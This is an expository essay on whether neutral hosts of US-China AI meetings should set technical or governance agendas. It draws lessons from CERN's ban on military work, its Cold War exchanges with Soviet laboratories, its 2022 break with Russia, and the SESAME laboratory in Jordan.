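# Technical and governance agendas in AI meetings between rival blocs

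## The choice facing neutral hosts of AI meetings

For some years governments and private institutes have held meetings between AI scientists and officials from the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful AI models. Sometimes a third country hosts, as Singapore did in 2025 when it gathered researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The host has to set the agenda before it sends the invitations. It can limit the meeting to scientific questions, such as what researchers have learned about the dangers of AI, how they test for them, and what they should study next. Or it can add questions about what companies may build and how one country would check up on the other. The choice affects who comes and what the meeting could change.

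The risks that prompt these meetings cross borders. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. They saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Deliberate harm means misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon or to cripple a country's hospitals and power supply. Unintentional harm includes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. No state can remove either risk alone. It can regulate its own companies, but a foreign system that helps a terrorist or escapes its operators can do damage anywhere. A state that holds its own companies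 back also has to reckon with a rival that does not. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slowdown to allow more safety work. In the same essay, he described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

### Hosts, tracks and science diplomacy

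A *cross-bloc meeting* brings together people from states or alliances that treat each other as rivals. A *neutral host* is a state or organisation that both sides accept as convener because neither sees it as acting for the other. Neutrality therefore depends on the guests' opinion, and they may doubt even Switzerland's. In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet atomic weapons ministry, argued for an eastern rival to CERN, the new European physics laboratory in Geneva. He thought that paying for a share of CERN would not guarantee the communist countries access to it if there were "possible complications". Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (2025), take this as a hint that the host state might not be neutral.

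Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. *Track 1* meetings are talks between officials. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the two governments agreed on another round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). *Track 1.5* meetings bring together officials and private experts. In 2013 the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) sent a delegation to two such dialogues in Beijing. It included a former national security adviser, a former chief of naval operations, and Pentagon and State Department officials. *Track 2* meetings involve only private experts. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, discussed the experience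 in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

Neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries official weight. According to USIP, they offer a private setting for conversations that officials sometimes cannot or will not hold. The convener need not be a state. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes non-government organisations as creating the neutral ground. Such a host can also invite people whom official talks leave out. Lim and Kok pointed out that the AI incident alert system that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 had no role for private companies, although such companies build the models.

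Whether a meeting is official or private does not determine whether it covers rules or research. The September agreement, as reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says the official dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which obliges nobody to do anything. The private scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, by contrast, have proposed *red lines*, which are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that the parties would agree never to allow.

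Meetings between scientists from rival states also fall under *science diplomacy*, the use of scientific cooperation to serve relations between states, and of diplomacy to serve science. The phrase owes much of its currency to the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), which Britain's science academy produced with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The two bodies distinguished three senses:

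- *Science in diplomacy* informs foreign policy with scientific advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it reviews climate research for governments.
- *Diplomacy for science* makes it easier for researchers in different countries to work together, for instance through agreements on funding or help with visas.
- *Science for diplomacy* uses cooperation between scientists to improve relations between their countries. In 2004, after Libya had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, its first bilateral treaty with the United States was a scientific agreement.

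An AI meeting may pursue several aims and achieve only one. Researchers can find a better way to test a model while their governments go on distrusting each other, and participants can spend a cordial week together without learning anything new. The Royal Society and AAAS counted Track 2 talks as science for diplomacy, on the conditions that the private participants remain credible and influential and that officials recognise what they are doing. When the American and Soviet academies met during the Cold War, both sides openly acknowledged that the scientists would report back to their political leaders.

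*Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025) reduced the Royal Society and AAAS scheme to two dimensions: science impacting diplomacy and diplomacy impacting science. People had been confusing the three similar phrases, and some activities fitted more than one. In 2010 the two bodies had called the values of science "the same the world over". By 2025 they doubted that leading scientific nations all shared them, and they described science diplomacy as a tool that states use for their own ends, including rivalry. The older division is still useful to a host because it separates purposes that are easily mixed together in an agenda. According to the Royal Society's summary, participants at the November 2023 roundtable that preceded the revision also found the older division a useful structure, though in need of some clarification.

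### Five kinds of question

A *technical agenda* covers only scientific findings, methods and research priorities. A *governance agenda* includes what states or companies must, may or must not do, and how anyone would check that they comply. These are best understood as the ends of a scale, since many topics belong partly to both. Five kinds of question fall along this scale, listed here in order of how far an answer binds a government.

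| Kind of question | What an answer asks of a government | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Research results | To accept a finding | The view of the Bletchley signatories that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Research priorities | To encourage or fund certain work | The safety research topics in the Singapore Consensus of 2025 |
| Risk thresholds and test standards | To judge models by a shared measure | The American plan to exchange practices with China for testing models before release |
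| Verification methods | To let a rival check, and so to reveal something | How could one country confirm that another had kept to a limit on the size of a training run? |
| Commitments and red lines | To do something, or refrain from it | The agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must take part in major military decisions |

Test standards belong to both the technical and the governance agendas. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a beginner to make a pathogen, and scientists in any country can repeat the measurement. Someone then has to decide how much help is too much, and that decision determines which models a company may release. The American plan stops well short of that decision. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models, as ChinaTechNews.com's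 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Each side could take part in such an exchange without changing its own tests.

*Verification*, meaning the methods by which one party checks that another keeps a commitment, also combines technical and governance questions. Engineers can study whether a data centre's electricity use reveals the size of a training run, but only a government can decide to allow the measuring instruments into the data centre.

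How binding an answer is and how hard it is to reach are separate questions. Trump and Xi reached their commitment on military AI within a single summit in November 2026. Bessent's description of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes human involvement and unspecified "other safeguards" but no means of checking compliance. Such a promise may well be easier to agree on than an inspection scheme, which sits lower on the scale.

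Research is not always the easier topic to agree on. The Royal Society and AAAS noted that the United States and China left AI and semiconductors out of their renewed agreement on science and technology cooperation. A convener can exclude a subject as well as a kind of question. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials did this in September 2026, when they proposed the system to their Chinese counterparts in Manhattan and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

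### The case for a technical agenda

The argument for leaving rules off the programme has four premises.

1. Rivals can agree on facts where they cannot agree on interests.
2. Contact between their experts builds trust and expertise.
3. Governance topics drive participants away.
4. Good rules need knowledge that has to come first.

The Royal Society and AAAS made the strongest statement on facts in 2010. They called science a "non-ideological environment" and thought that cooperation on the scientific side of a sensitive issue might sometimes be the only way to start a wider political dialogue. Their example was the technology for verifying nuclear arms agreements, one of the few subjects on which Americans and Soviets worked together during the Cold War.

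Advocates of contact expect different benefits from it. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy* says that unofficial dialogues reduce mistrust between great powers because each side learns about the other. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argued that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit does not require trust, and a Chinese official might see it as a reason not to attend.

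The worry that delegations will stay away draws on public statements by both governments. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. But Xi's government resists measures that could stop China from catching up, Lim and Kok observed. A host that proposes to discuss limits on AI development therefore risks losing either delegation.

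The 2010 discussion of nuclear disarmament offers a model for building knowledge. The Royal Society and AAAS thought it might be premature to concentrate on the last stages of disarmament, and suggested first working out what science a verification regime would need. They cited a proposal by Norway's foreign minister for an intergovernmental panel, which could begin with the technical aspects of disarmament and then set a research agenda. By the same reasoning, nobody could sensibly limit a dangerous AI capability before scientists could measure it.

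### The case against it

Opponents of a purely technical agenda argue that the danger comes more from competition than from ignorance. They say companies and governments already know enough to be worried but press on because a rival would otherwise overtake them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the proposed alert system would be easy to achieve. But he told Lim and Kok that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change", since companies on both sides would keep looking for an advantage.

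Shared research also does not oblige companies or governments to act on it. A company can accept that a training method is safer and still decline to use it because it costs more or takes longer. Endorsing a list of research priorities does not commit a government to do anything about that company.

Arms control can also take decades. States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925. By the Royal Society's chronology, negotiations on a ban on producing and stockpiling them began only in the 1980s, and the convention entered into force in 1997, 72 years after the ban on use. The premise about AI is that dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, before research could lead to trust and then to rules.

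The remaining objection concerns motives. A government under pressure to act can present a scientific meeting as action, and a company that dislikes regulation can try to delay it by asking for more studies. The Royal Society and AAAS acknowledged in their revision that some critics have accused science diplomacy in general of being a front for less savoury national interests.

A person could accept all eight premises without contradiction. Facts may be easier to agree on than limits, but agreeing on them may restrain nobody. Discussing rules may drive participants away, but the world may still need rules soon. The dispute is about what happens after a technical meeting. Supporters of such meetings expect agreement on facts to lead to commitments in time, while opponents expect the process to stop at the facts or reach commitments too late. Physicists, seismologists and arms control experts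 from rival blocs have been meeting since the 1950s, sometimes with rules on the agenda and sometimes without, so there is a record of whether commitments followed.

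## CERN's exclusion of military work and its exchange with the Soviet bloc

CERN is the usual example of a technical agenda that worked. Twelve European governments founded the laboratory in Geneva in 1954 to study subatomic particles, under a treaty that excluded weapons work. It exchanged physicists with the Soviet Union from 1960, and later equipment too, while the two blocs aimed nuclear missiles at each other. SESAME, a laboratory shared by hostile neighbours in the Middle East, followed CERN's model. People who want an international institution for AI often ask for a "CERN for AI".

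### What Article II rules out

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It limits CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it, and requires the results of its experiments and theory to be "published or otherwise made generally available".

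The ban on military work lets a government admit a rival's physicists to the laboratory without exposing weapons research to them. The duty to publish makes espionage less useful, because a visitor who reports everything to an intelligence service reveals little that colleagues at home could not soon read in a journal. It also reduces suspicion, because outsiders can compare the laboratory's papers with its machines and staff, and would probably notice if a large share of the work never appeared. The ban and the duty to publish depend on each other. A civilian laboratory with secret results would still be worth spying on, and outsiders could not be sure that it was civilian.

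Article III of CERN's convention requires member states to help people and technical information move, but their visa rules still apply. They may also withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, so joining CERN never obliged a state to open a weapons laboratory.

Article II also does not cover what CERN's physicists do elsewhere. The American theorist Murray Gell-Mann was a guest at the laboratory when the leaked Pentagon Papers linked him to JASON, a secret group that advised the US Department of Defense on the Vietnam War. He had helped plan a barrier against infiltration along the Ho Chi Minh trail, as Hof, Ienna and Turchetti recount in *The Protest that Never Was*. CERN's managers postponed his lectures for fear of a protest, but he had broken none of the laboratory's rules.

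### Why Rabi wanted an accelerator and no reactor

The proposal behind CERN came from Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate at Columbia University. He attended a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950 as a member of the US delegation and, with the State Department's authorisation, won a resolution in favour of regional research centres, above all in Western Europe. Governments could pool their money at these centres for equipment that none could afford alone. The historian John Krige told the story from the American side in Physics Today (2004).

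Rabi insisted that the laboratory have no nuclear reactor. Many European physicists had thought he meant it to have both a reactor and a large accelerator, a machine that drives particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. His model, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, had both. But governments associated reactors with atomic power, and Rabi expected each government to put its national interest and its private dealings with Washington ahead of any shared laboratory that contained one. An accelerator could help rebuild European physics without directly adding to any member's industrial or military strength.

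At the time, high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and Krige writes that any mention of physics brought to mind bombs, power stations and state secrets. Rabi had picked out a part of nuclear science that governments were willing to share.

He wanted to help because he had learned much of his physics in Europe in the 1920s, but his plan also suited American policy. President Truman had just backed developing the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. If Europeans did more of the basic research, Americans could draw on it. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin all rested on discoveries from abroad.

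Allied law still forbade Germans to do applied nuclear physics or build reactors. An international accelerator laboratory would also let West German physicists return to leading research while confining them to non-military work. It fitted the Marshall Plan, through which the United States hoped to rebuild Western Europe so that it could resist communism.

American officials also saw scientific exchange as a source of intelligence. In May 1950 a State Department panel that included Rabi recommended it as a discreet way for American scientists to judge the abilities of colleagues in the Soviet Union and elsewhere, through "collaborative and constructive discussion". Krige concludes that CERN could serve as a base for informal intelligence gathering, but his evidence concerns intentions, and he gives no instance of an American using the laboratory this way. Still, the panel's recommendation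 suggests that Washington saw no conflict between keeping a laboratory free of military work and using it to learn about a rival.

The exclusion was therefore a political choice, and at first it did not bring rival blocs together. CERN's founders included France and West Germany, which had been at war a decade earlier, but Yugoslavia, the only communist state among them, belonged to neither bloc.

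### Dubna and Serpukhov

Communists noticed the American interest in CERN. In 1953 an anonymous pamphlet in France and Switzerland described the laboratory as part of an American plan to take over science, and Geneva's communist party tried and failed to stop it through a referendum. When Soviet physicists informally proposed in 1955 that their country join, CERN turned them down. It had decided to admit no new members for at least two years.

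Boris Vannikov, the Soviet deputy minister who doubted that communist countries could count on access to CERN, also complained about the United States. It was not a member, but he had "no doubt" that it would make extensive use of the laboratory's results, according to Hof and colleagues. Vannikov saw that publishing results, which was supposed to reassure outsiders, would most help those best equipped to apply them, who in 1955 were the Americans.

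The Soviet Union responded to CERN with a rival laboratory. In March 1956 eleven communist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, on a site that included formerly classified military facilities. Vannikov's ministry had planned from the start for JINR to exchange data and staff with CERN. The founders voted against putting "Eastern" in its name so that other states could join more easily, much as CERN's founders had left "Europe" out of the terms of membership. Moscow told the countries it invited that a powerful accelerator of their own would give them a secure basis for working with the capitalist West. This proved correct, because once each bloc had a laboratory, neither had to ask for access to the other's as a favor.

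The exchanges began small in July 1960, when three physicists from Dubna came to CERN for six months on Swiss visas. Two CERN researchers later spent six months at Dubna. A much bigger agreement followed in 1967, the year a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov reached 76 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the highest energy in the world and well over twice what CERN's could reach. CERN's director-general signed the agreement in Moscow on 4 July. CERN would supply a system to eject the particle beam from the Soviet accelerator and a separator to sort the particles, and mixed teams would build and test the separator. Soviet specialists came to Geneva to learn how to run the equipment, which they could not have learned from drawings alone.

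In return, CERN's physicists could work at energies that no Western accelerator would reach for several years. Their managers also wanted to show that the laboratory was independent of the United States. Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's science policy committee, thought the project "of a political rather than scientific nature" and expected trouble persuading his authorities to pay for it if its scientific value was doubtful.

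American physicists also wanted to use the Serpukhov machine, but they had to wait because Washington and Moscow each demanded strict reciprocity, with equivalent specialists and resources and a balanced flow of information, and because American laboratories worked under tighter security rules. The first long American stay that Hof and colleagues could document was in 1970, when six people spent six months there. CERN had gained access earlier because it accepted an uneven exchange, in which it provided mainly instruments and the Soviet side provided mainly access.

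The terms of the exchange changed as CERN came to need Serpukhov less. By 1972 an American accelerator in Illinois had overtaken Serpukhov, and CERN was building a 300 GeV accelerator of its own. Soviet physicists now wanted to come to Geneva, and CERN asked them for money and equipment. Before renewing the agreement in 1975, CERN's managers waited for the outcome of the Helsinki conference on European security, because member governments' foreign policies would determine how much contact with the East CERN could allow. Physicists from the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union also discussed a "world accelerator" that all three would own, but governments never built it.

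This sequence casts some doubt on the hope that technical contact leads to agreement on harder matters. The exchange grew when relations between governments improved, and CERN's managers held back when they were unsure of diplomatic relations. Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon, not the laboratories, put nuclear disarmament and accelerator physics together in the programme the two leaders agreed on in 1973. Scientists who wanted to discuss the weapons themselves went elsewhere, mainly to the Pugwash conferences.

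### The trouble with computers

Sending equipment was harder than sending people. The United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Switzerland interpreted the rules loosely, and CERN could often declare its own shipments. For shipments to Serpukhov, however, it also needed permission from the countries where some of the components were made. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and similar items, so the Soviet physicists had to find replacements.

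A larger dispute arose when the British company International Computers Limited wanted to sell two computers to the Serpukhov institute for more than £5 million and Washington objected. The dispute drew in the CIA and CoCom and caused serious friction between Britain and the United States, as Panoutsopoulos describes in *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the sale with Nixon in December 1970. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would contain conditions to ensure that the computers served "solely" peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971).

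A computer that reconstructs particle tracks can also do weapons calculations. The institute's civilian purpose therefore could not settle the argument, and the British had to offer conditions on the computers' use as well. Article II did not help because it applied to CERN, not to the Soviet laboratory where the computers would be installed.

### Keeping politics out

CERN's managers thought that exchange with the East also required silence on politics. Under staff rules of 1955, employees needed the director-general's approval to engage in political activity. In 1972 between a quarter and a third of the personnel signed a petition asking the member states to press Washington to stop its attacks on North Vietnam. A committee of the member states' representatives blocked its publication, and the governments never received it. Hof, Ienna and Turchetti attribute this strictness partly to fear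 of offending Switzerland and the United States, and partly to the wish to protect collaboration with the Soviet Union.

The exchange survived the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which came two months after CERN had packed a large shipment for Serpukhov. The two laboratories completed their first joint experiments by the end of the year, and the following April CERN's leading theorist told American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the arrangement. The invasion had more effect on the physicists who were setting up the European Physical Society. Many came to see the society as a way to spread liberal-democratic values and support dissidents, according to Lalli in *Crafting Europe from CERN to Dubna*.

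The exchange faced a harder test in 1977, when Soviet authorities arrested Yuri Orlov, an accelerator physicist. Orlov had founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to press his government to respect the human rights provisions it had signed in 1975. A court sentenced him to seven years of forced labour. Georges Charpak and other physicists at CERN formed a committee on his behalf and asked political leaders in the member states for support. JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR* reported that more than 2,400 U.S. scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates, had announced that they would severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union over the imprisonment of Orlov and another dissident, Anatoly Shcharansky.

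CERN did not follow them. In 1978 and 1981, the committee that prepared meetings of the CERN Council, the governing body of member states, kept Soviet human rights off the Council's agenda and chose to discuss the subject only outside official meetings. In December 1982 the committee recommended that cooperation continue, having in mind a large new accelerator that the Soviet Union planned at Serpukhov.

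Orlov survived the camp and a period of exile in Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually let him leave for the United States. He spent a sabbatical at CERN in 1988 and 1989. In CERN's *Yuri Orlov* (2020), former members of his committee attribute his release to continuing international pressure. They are not neutral, since they organised some of that pressure, but nobody seems to have claimed that the exchange programme freed him. Keeping his case off the agenda protected CERN's access to Soviet machines, but it also gave up any influence that access might have provided over how the Soviet Union treated physicists.

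### The break with Russia

CERN's long practice of cooperating regardless of political conflict ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an associate member, on 24 February 2022. On 8 March the Council suspended Russia's observer status. In spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their publications. In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew its five-year agreements with Russia and Belarus, which would otherwise have continued automatically. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. Scientists of either nationality could stay if an institution outside both countries employed them, according to CERN (2023).

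CERN's members decided on the 2022 exclusion themselves. Hof and colleagues link it to United Nations sanctions, but this seems to be a mistake, because the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, imposed none over the invasion. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) points out that CERN had excluded a country only once before. In 1993 it ended cooperation with Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a mandatory decision of the Security Council.

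Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN, including several hundred from Dubna, to whom CERN's break with Russia did not apply. About 90 people were able to stay by finding posts in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but had access to data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had promised for upgrades. These figures come from Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

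The Council let cooperation with the institute at Dubna continue because the institute is an international organisation with its own agreement, but only for existing work and the people already involved. For a Russian student who has not yet worked with CERN, this is little different from a complete ban.

Physicists disagreed about these decisions. Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian scientific institutes had endorsed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, wanted Dubna excluded too. She told Physics Today that it collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes that Western governments have sanctioned for seeking items for the Russian military. Russia also supplies nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its employees. Gerson Sher, who had spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union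 and its successor states, also favoured boycotting Dubna if its scientists were helping the war effort. He expected relationships to resume after the war.

On the other side, Hannes Jung and other physicists founded the Science4Peace Forum to defend cooperation. Its members, including the CERN theorist John Ellis, argue in a paper by Altmann and colleagues that the exclusion wasted knowledge and money and may push embittered scientists into military research. They report that many of those who had to leave would refuse to come back. Tanja Rindler-Daller, a physicist in Vienna, asked in *On CERN and Russia* why CERN had not stopped working with Americans over Vietnam or Iraq, or with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan.

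CERN's past makes her charge hard to answer, because the laboratory had suppressed protest over Vietnam and kept working with Moscow throughout the Afghan war. One can reply that Russia invaded a state associated with CERN and that Russian institutes publicly took sides. The prediction about military research remains a guess, though a reasonable one. Article II could not protect the exchange, because it regulates CERN's work but leaves members free to decide whom they work with.

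Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Russia still had a role in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, despite the European Union's sanctions. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* states that CERN has also kept its agreement with Dubna, with the restrictions of March 2022 in place. Russia's legal position probably explains why ITER and CERN have treated it differently. Russia is one of ITER's seven members, whereas at CERN it was an observer with an agreement that the Council could let lapse. ITER and CERN are both civilian, so their purpose cannot explain the difference.

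### Could AI have a civilian laboratory?

Other institutions have rules like Article II, known in Germany as *civil clauses*. The Science Council of Japan promised in 1950 that its scientists would never do research for war, and many German universities limit themselves to peaceful purposes. Governments have begun to question these promises. In January 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civil and military uses. That June the directors of DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion on whether to allow military research there, and opponents responded with a petition. Altmann and colleagues, who oppose the change, note that the Commission's defence plan of March 2025 explicitly covers AI for both offensive and defensive purposes.

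If civilian and military work are becoming hard to separate in particle physics, they will be harder to separate in AI. Rabi chose a machine that would not directly strengthen any member's industry or armed forces, and he ruled out a reactor because it would. A large general-purpose AI model is like the reactor in this respect. The same model can write software for a hospital and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, and no property of the model marks it as civilian.

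This puts the two rules of Article II in conflict. At CERN, openness supported the ban on weapons work, but for the most capable AI models it would undermine the ban's purpose. An AI laboratory could refuse all work for armies, but if it published a powerful model in full, any army or terrorist group could use it. If it kept the model secret to prevent this, visitors from a rival state would have something to steal, and outsiders would lose their assurance that the work was peaceful.

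Ownership is a further obstacle. Governments paid for CERN's accelerators and could offer each other time on them. Private companies hold the strongest AI models, so a government would need a company's consent, or a law compelling it, to bring its model to a shared laboratory. Knowledge of how to train a better model also has a commercial value that knowledge of subatomic particles lacks, which gives companies good reason to withhold whatever would help a competitor, even one from a friendly country. Commerce can encourage some exchange, as it did when Britain wanted to sell computers to Serpukhov, but a company can profit from selling a product to a rival without teaching the rival to make it.

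A narrower laboratory might avoid some of these problems by studying how to test and control models without building the most powerful ones, and by publishing only results that would not also make models more dangerous. That would be closer to Rabi's choice than most proposals for a "CERN for AI" are.

In February 2025 the European Commission compared CERN to InvestAI, its plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres where companies and scientists would train advanced models. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented the plan as a way for Europe to compete in a race that others thought the United States and China were leading. InvestAI resembles CERN as Rabi first conceived it, because it pools resources within one bloc, but Rabi took care to avoid seeking industrial advantage and the Commission did not. A month later the Commission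 issued its defence plan, which emphasised military AI. For these reasons, a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to regard InvestAI as neutral.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would also be exclusive and highly secure, which is nearly the opposite of CERN's rule on publication. Military work could not simply be excluded from the agreement, because the moratorium would have to bind the members' own armed forces too. China would have to join or at least observe the moratorium, or the others would be restraining themselves while a rival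 continued. Hausenloy and his co-authors expressly did not address whether a moratorium was politically feasible. Before the laboratory could open, states would have to agree on who may build advanced AI and how to stop anyone else, whereas CERN's founders only had to agree on a machine that had little military use.

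## SESAME, a shared laboratory for hostile neighbours

SESAME (Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East) is a laboratory near Amman, Jordan. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Unlike CERN's founders, SESAME's had not ended their conflicts before they built a laboratory together. When the laboratory opened in 2017, Middle East Eye's *Science and politics collide* noted that Iran does not recognise Israel and that Turkey and Cyprus have no diplomatic relations with each other.

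A synchrotron light source sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend the electrons' path, which makes them give off intense X-rays and infrared light that scientists use to examine the structure of samples ranging from batteries to ancient teeth. The work suits hostile members because most of it has no direct military use and each team can study its own samples without joining a common project.

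### A second-hand machine from Berlin

The idea dates from 1993, soon after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords. At CERN, the Italian physicist Sergio Fubini told an Israeli colleague, Eliezer Rabinovici, that it was time to test his "idealism" about joint Arab-Israeli projects, as Rabinovici (2023) recalls in *From dreams to beams*. The two went to Cairo, where officials told them President Hosni Mubarak had decided to take politics out of scientific cooperation with Israel. In November 1995, about 100 scientists met for a week in a Bedouin tent at Dahab, on Egypt's Red Sea coast. At an Egyptian minister's request, everyone stood in silence for Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, whom an Israeli extremist had murdered a few weeks earlier.

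Then a new wave of terrorism made it dangerous for the scientists to meet in the region. "The buses began to explode", Rabinovici told Scientific American in *Particles for Peace*. The conference had no successor there, and the group moved to Turin, where the German physicist Gus Voss suggested at a 1996 workshop that BESSY I, a synchrotron Berlin was about to dismantle, be moved to the Middle East. Germany agreed to give the machine away if someone else paid to take it apart and ship it, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, contributed to the cost.

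In 1999, at UNESCO's headquarters, governments set up an interim council led by Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN. In April 2000, after several rounds of secret voting, the council chose Jordan as the host from seven proposals, according to Toukan (2024), in *Herwig Schopper*. Jordan had diplomatic relations with all the parties, so they could all send delegations there. It also had a stake of its own, since it was a member and stood to gain a laboratory.

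SESAME formally came into existence in April 2004. By then its planners doubted that a rebuilt old machine would attract good scientists, so they decided that year to build a new ring with about three times the energy of BESSY I and to use the German parts to feed electrons into it. King Abdullah II opened the laboratory on 16 May 2017, and the first users arrived in July 2018. Rabinovici puts the whole effort at about 25 years, compared with less than ten for CERN.

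### How enemies share a council

Schopper solved the problem of recognition with a procedure from CERN's early history. A government joins SESAME by notifying UNESCO's director-general that it accepts the statutes, so Iran could join the same organisation as Israel without making a treaty with Israel.

The founders also copied much of the rest from CERN. Under the *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, each member has one vote on the governing Council and UNESCO has another. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to admit a member, appoint a director or approve the budget. With eight members, that is six of nine votes if everyone votes, so neither Iran nor Israel can block a decision alone.

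Expelling a member is much harder. The Council can do so only if the member has failed to fulfil its obligations under the statutes and all the other members agree. A majority that objected to Israel's conduct in Gaza could not simply vote Israel out, nor could Israel's friends remove Iran. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which was an observer, by letting an agreement lapse, but SESAME's rivals are full members. Their protection is not absolute, because three-quarters of the members can amend the statutes.

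SESAME's ban on military work differs slightly from CERN's. SESAME may not undertake "classified work for military purposes or other secret research", and it must eventually publish its results or make them generally available. CERN's convention rules out any concern with military requirements, secret or not. A SESAME user could presumably study an alloy that interests an air force, as long as the results were made public. SESAME's rule puts more weight on openness and is easier to apply, because a committee can more readily tell whether a project is secret than guess who will use its findings.

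Panels of international experts in four fields judge scientists' proposals to use the machine, and governments do not normally decide who gets time. According to Samar Hasnain, who chairs the review committee, 50–60% of projects receive time (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025, *SESAME*). An Iranian chemist and an Israeli one compete on the same terms, and neither needs the approval of the other's government. The one planned exception is a beamline (an experimental station fed by the ring) that Turkey paid for, where SESAME will reserve some time for Turkish users.

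The Council also leaves its members' conflicts off the agenda. Rabinovici describes its meetings as mostly "totally devoid of politics", and says that when a political matter came up, the Council sometimes isolated and removed it, but in other cases "a bitter taste remains". Participants told Times Higher Education's *Open, SESAME* that they had an implicit understanding to put politics aside. S4D4C's *SESAME* (2019), a policy brief from a European research project on science diplomacy, recommended promoting even the political side of SESAME's own vision "with care" so as not to import avoidable conflicts.

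### Who paid, and who did not

The members agreed to share the running costs, but most could not afford to build the machine. Jordan gave the land and paid for the building, which was completed in 2008 and then stood nearly empty. Rabinovici then asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million. The ministry agreed on condition that others contributed too, and in March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged that amount.

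The pledges persuaded outsiders to contribute. In 2013 the European Union provided €5 million, which CERN, working with SESAME, used to design and buy the magnets. In 2014 Italy gave €1 million for the components that accelerate the electrons. European laboratories donated most of the equipment for the beamlines. According to an opinion article in The Jordan Times, the EU was the largest donor, with more than €20 million in all.

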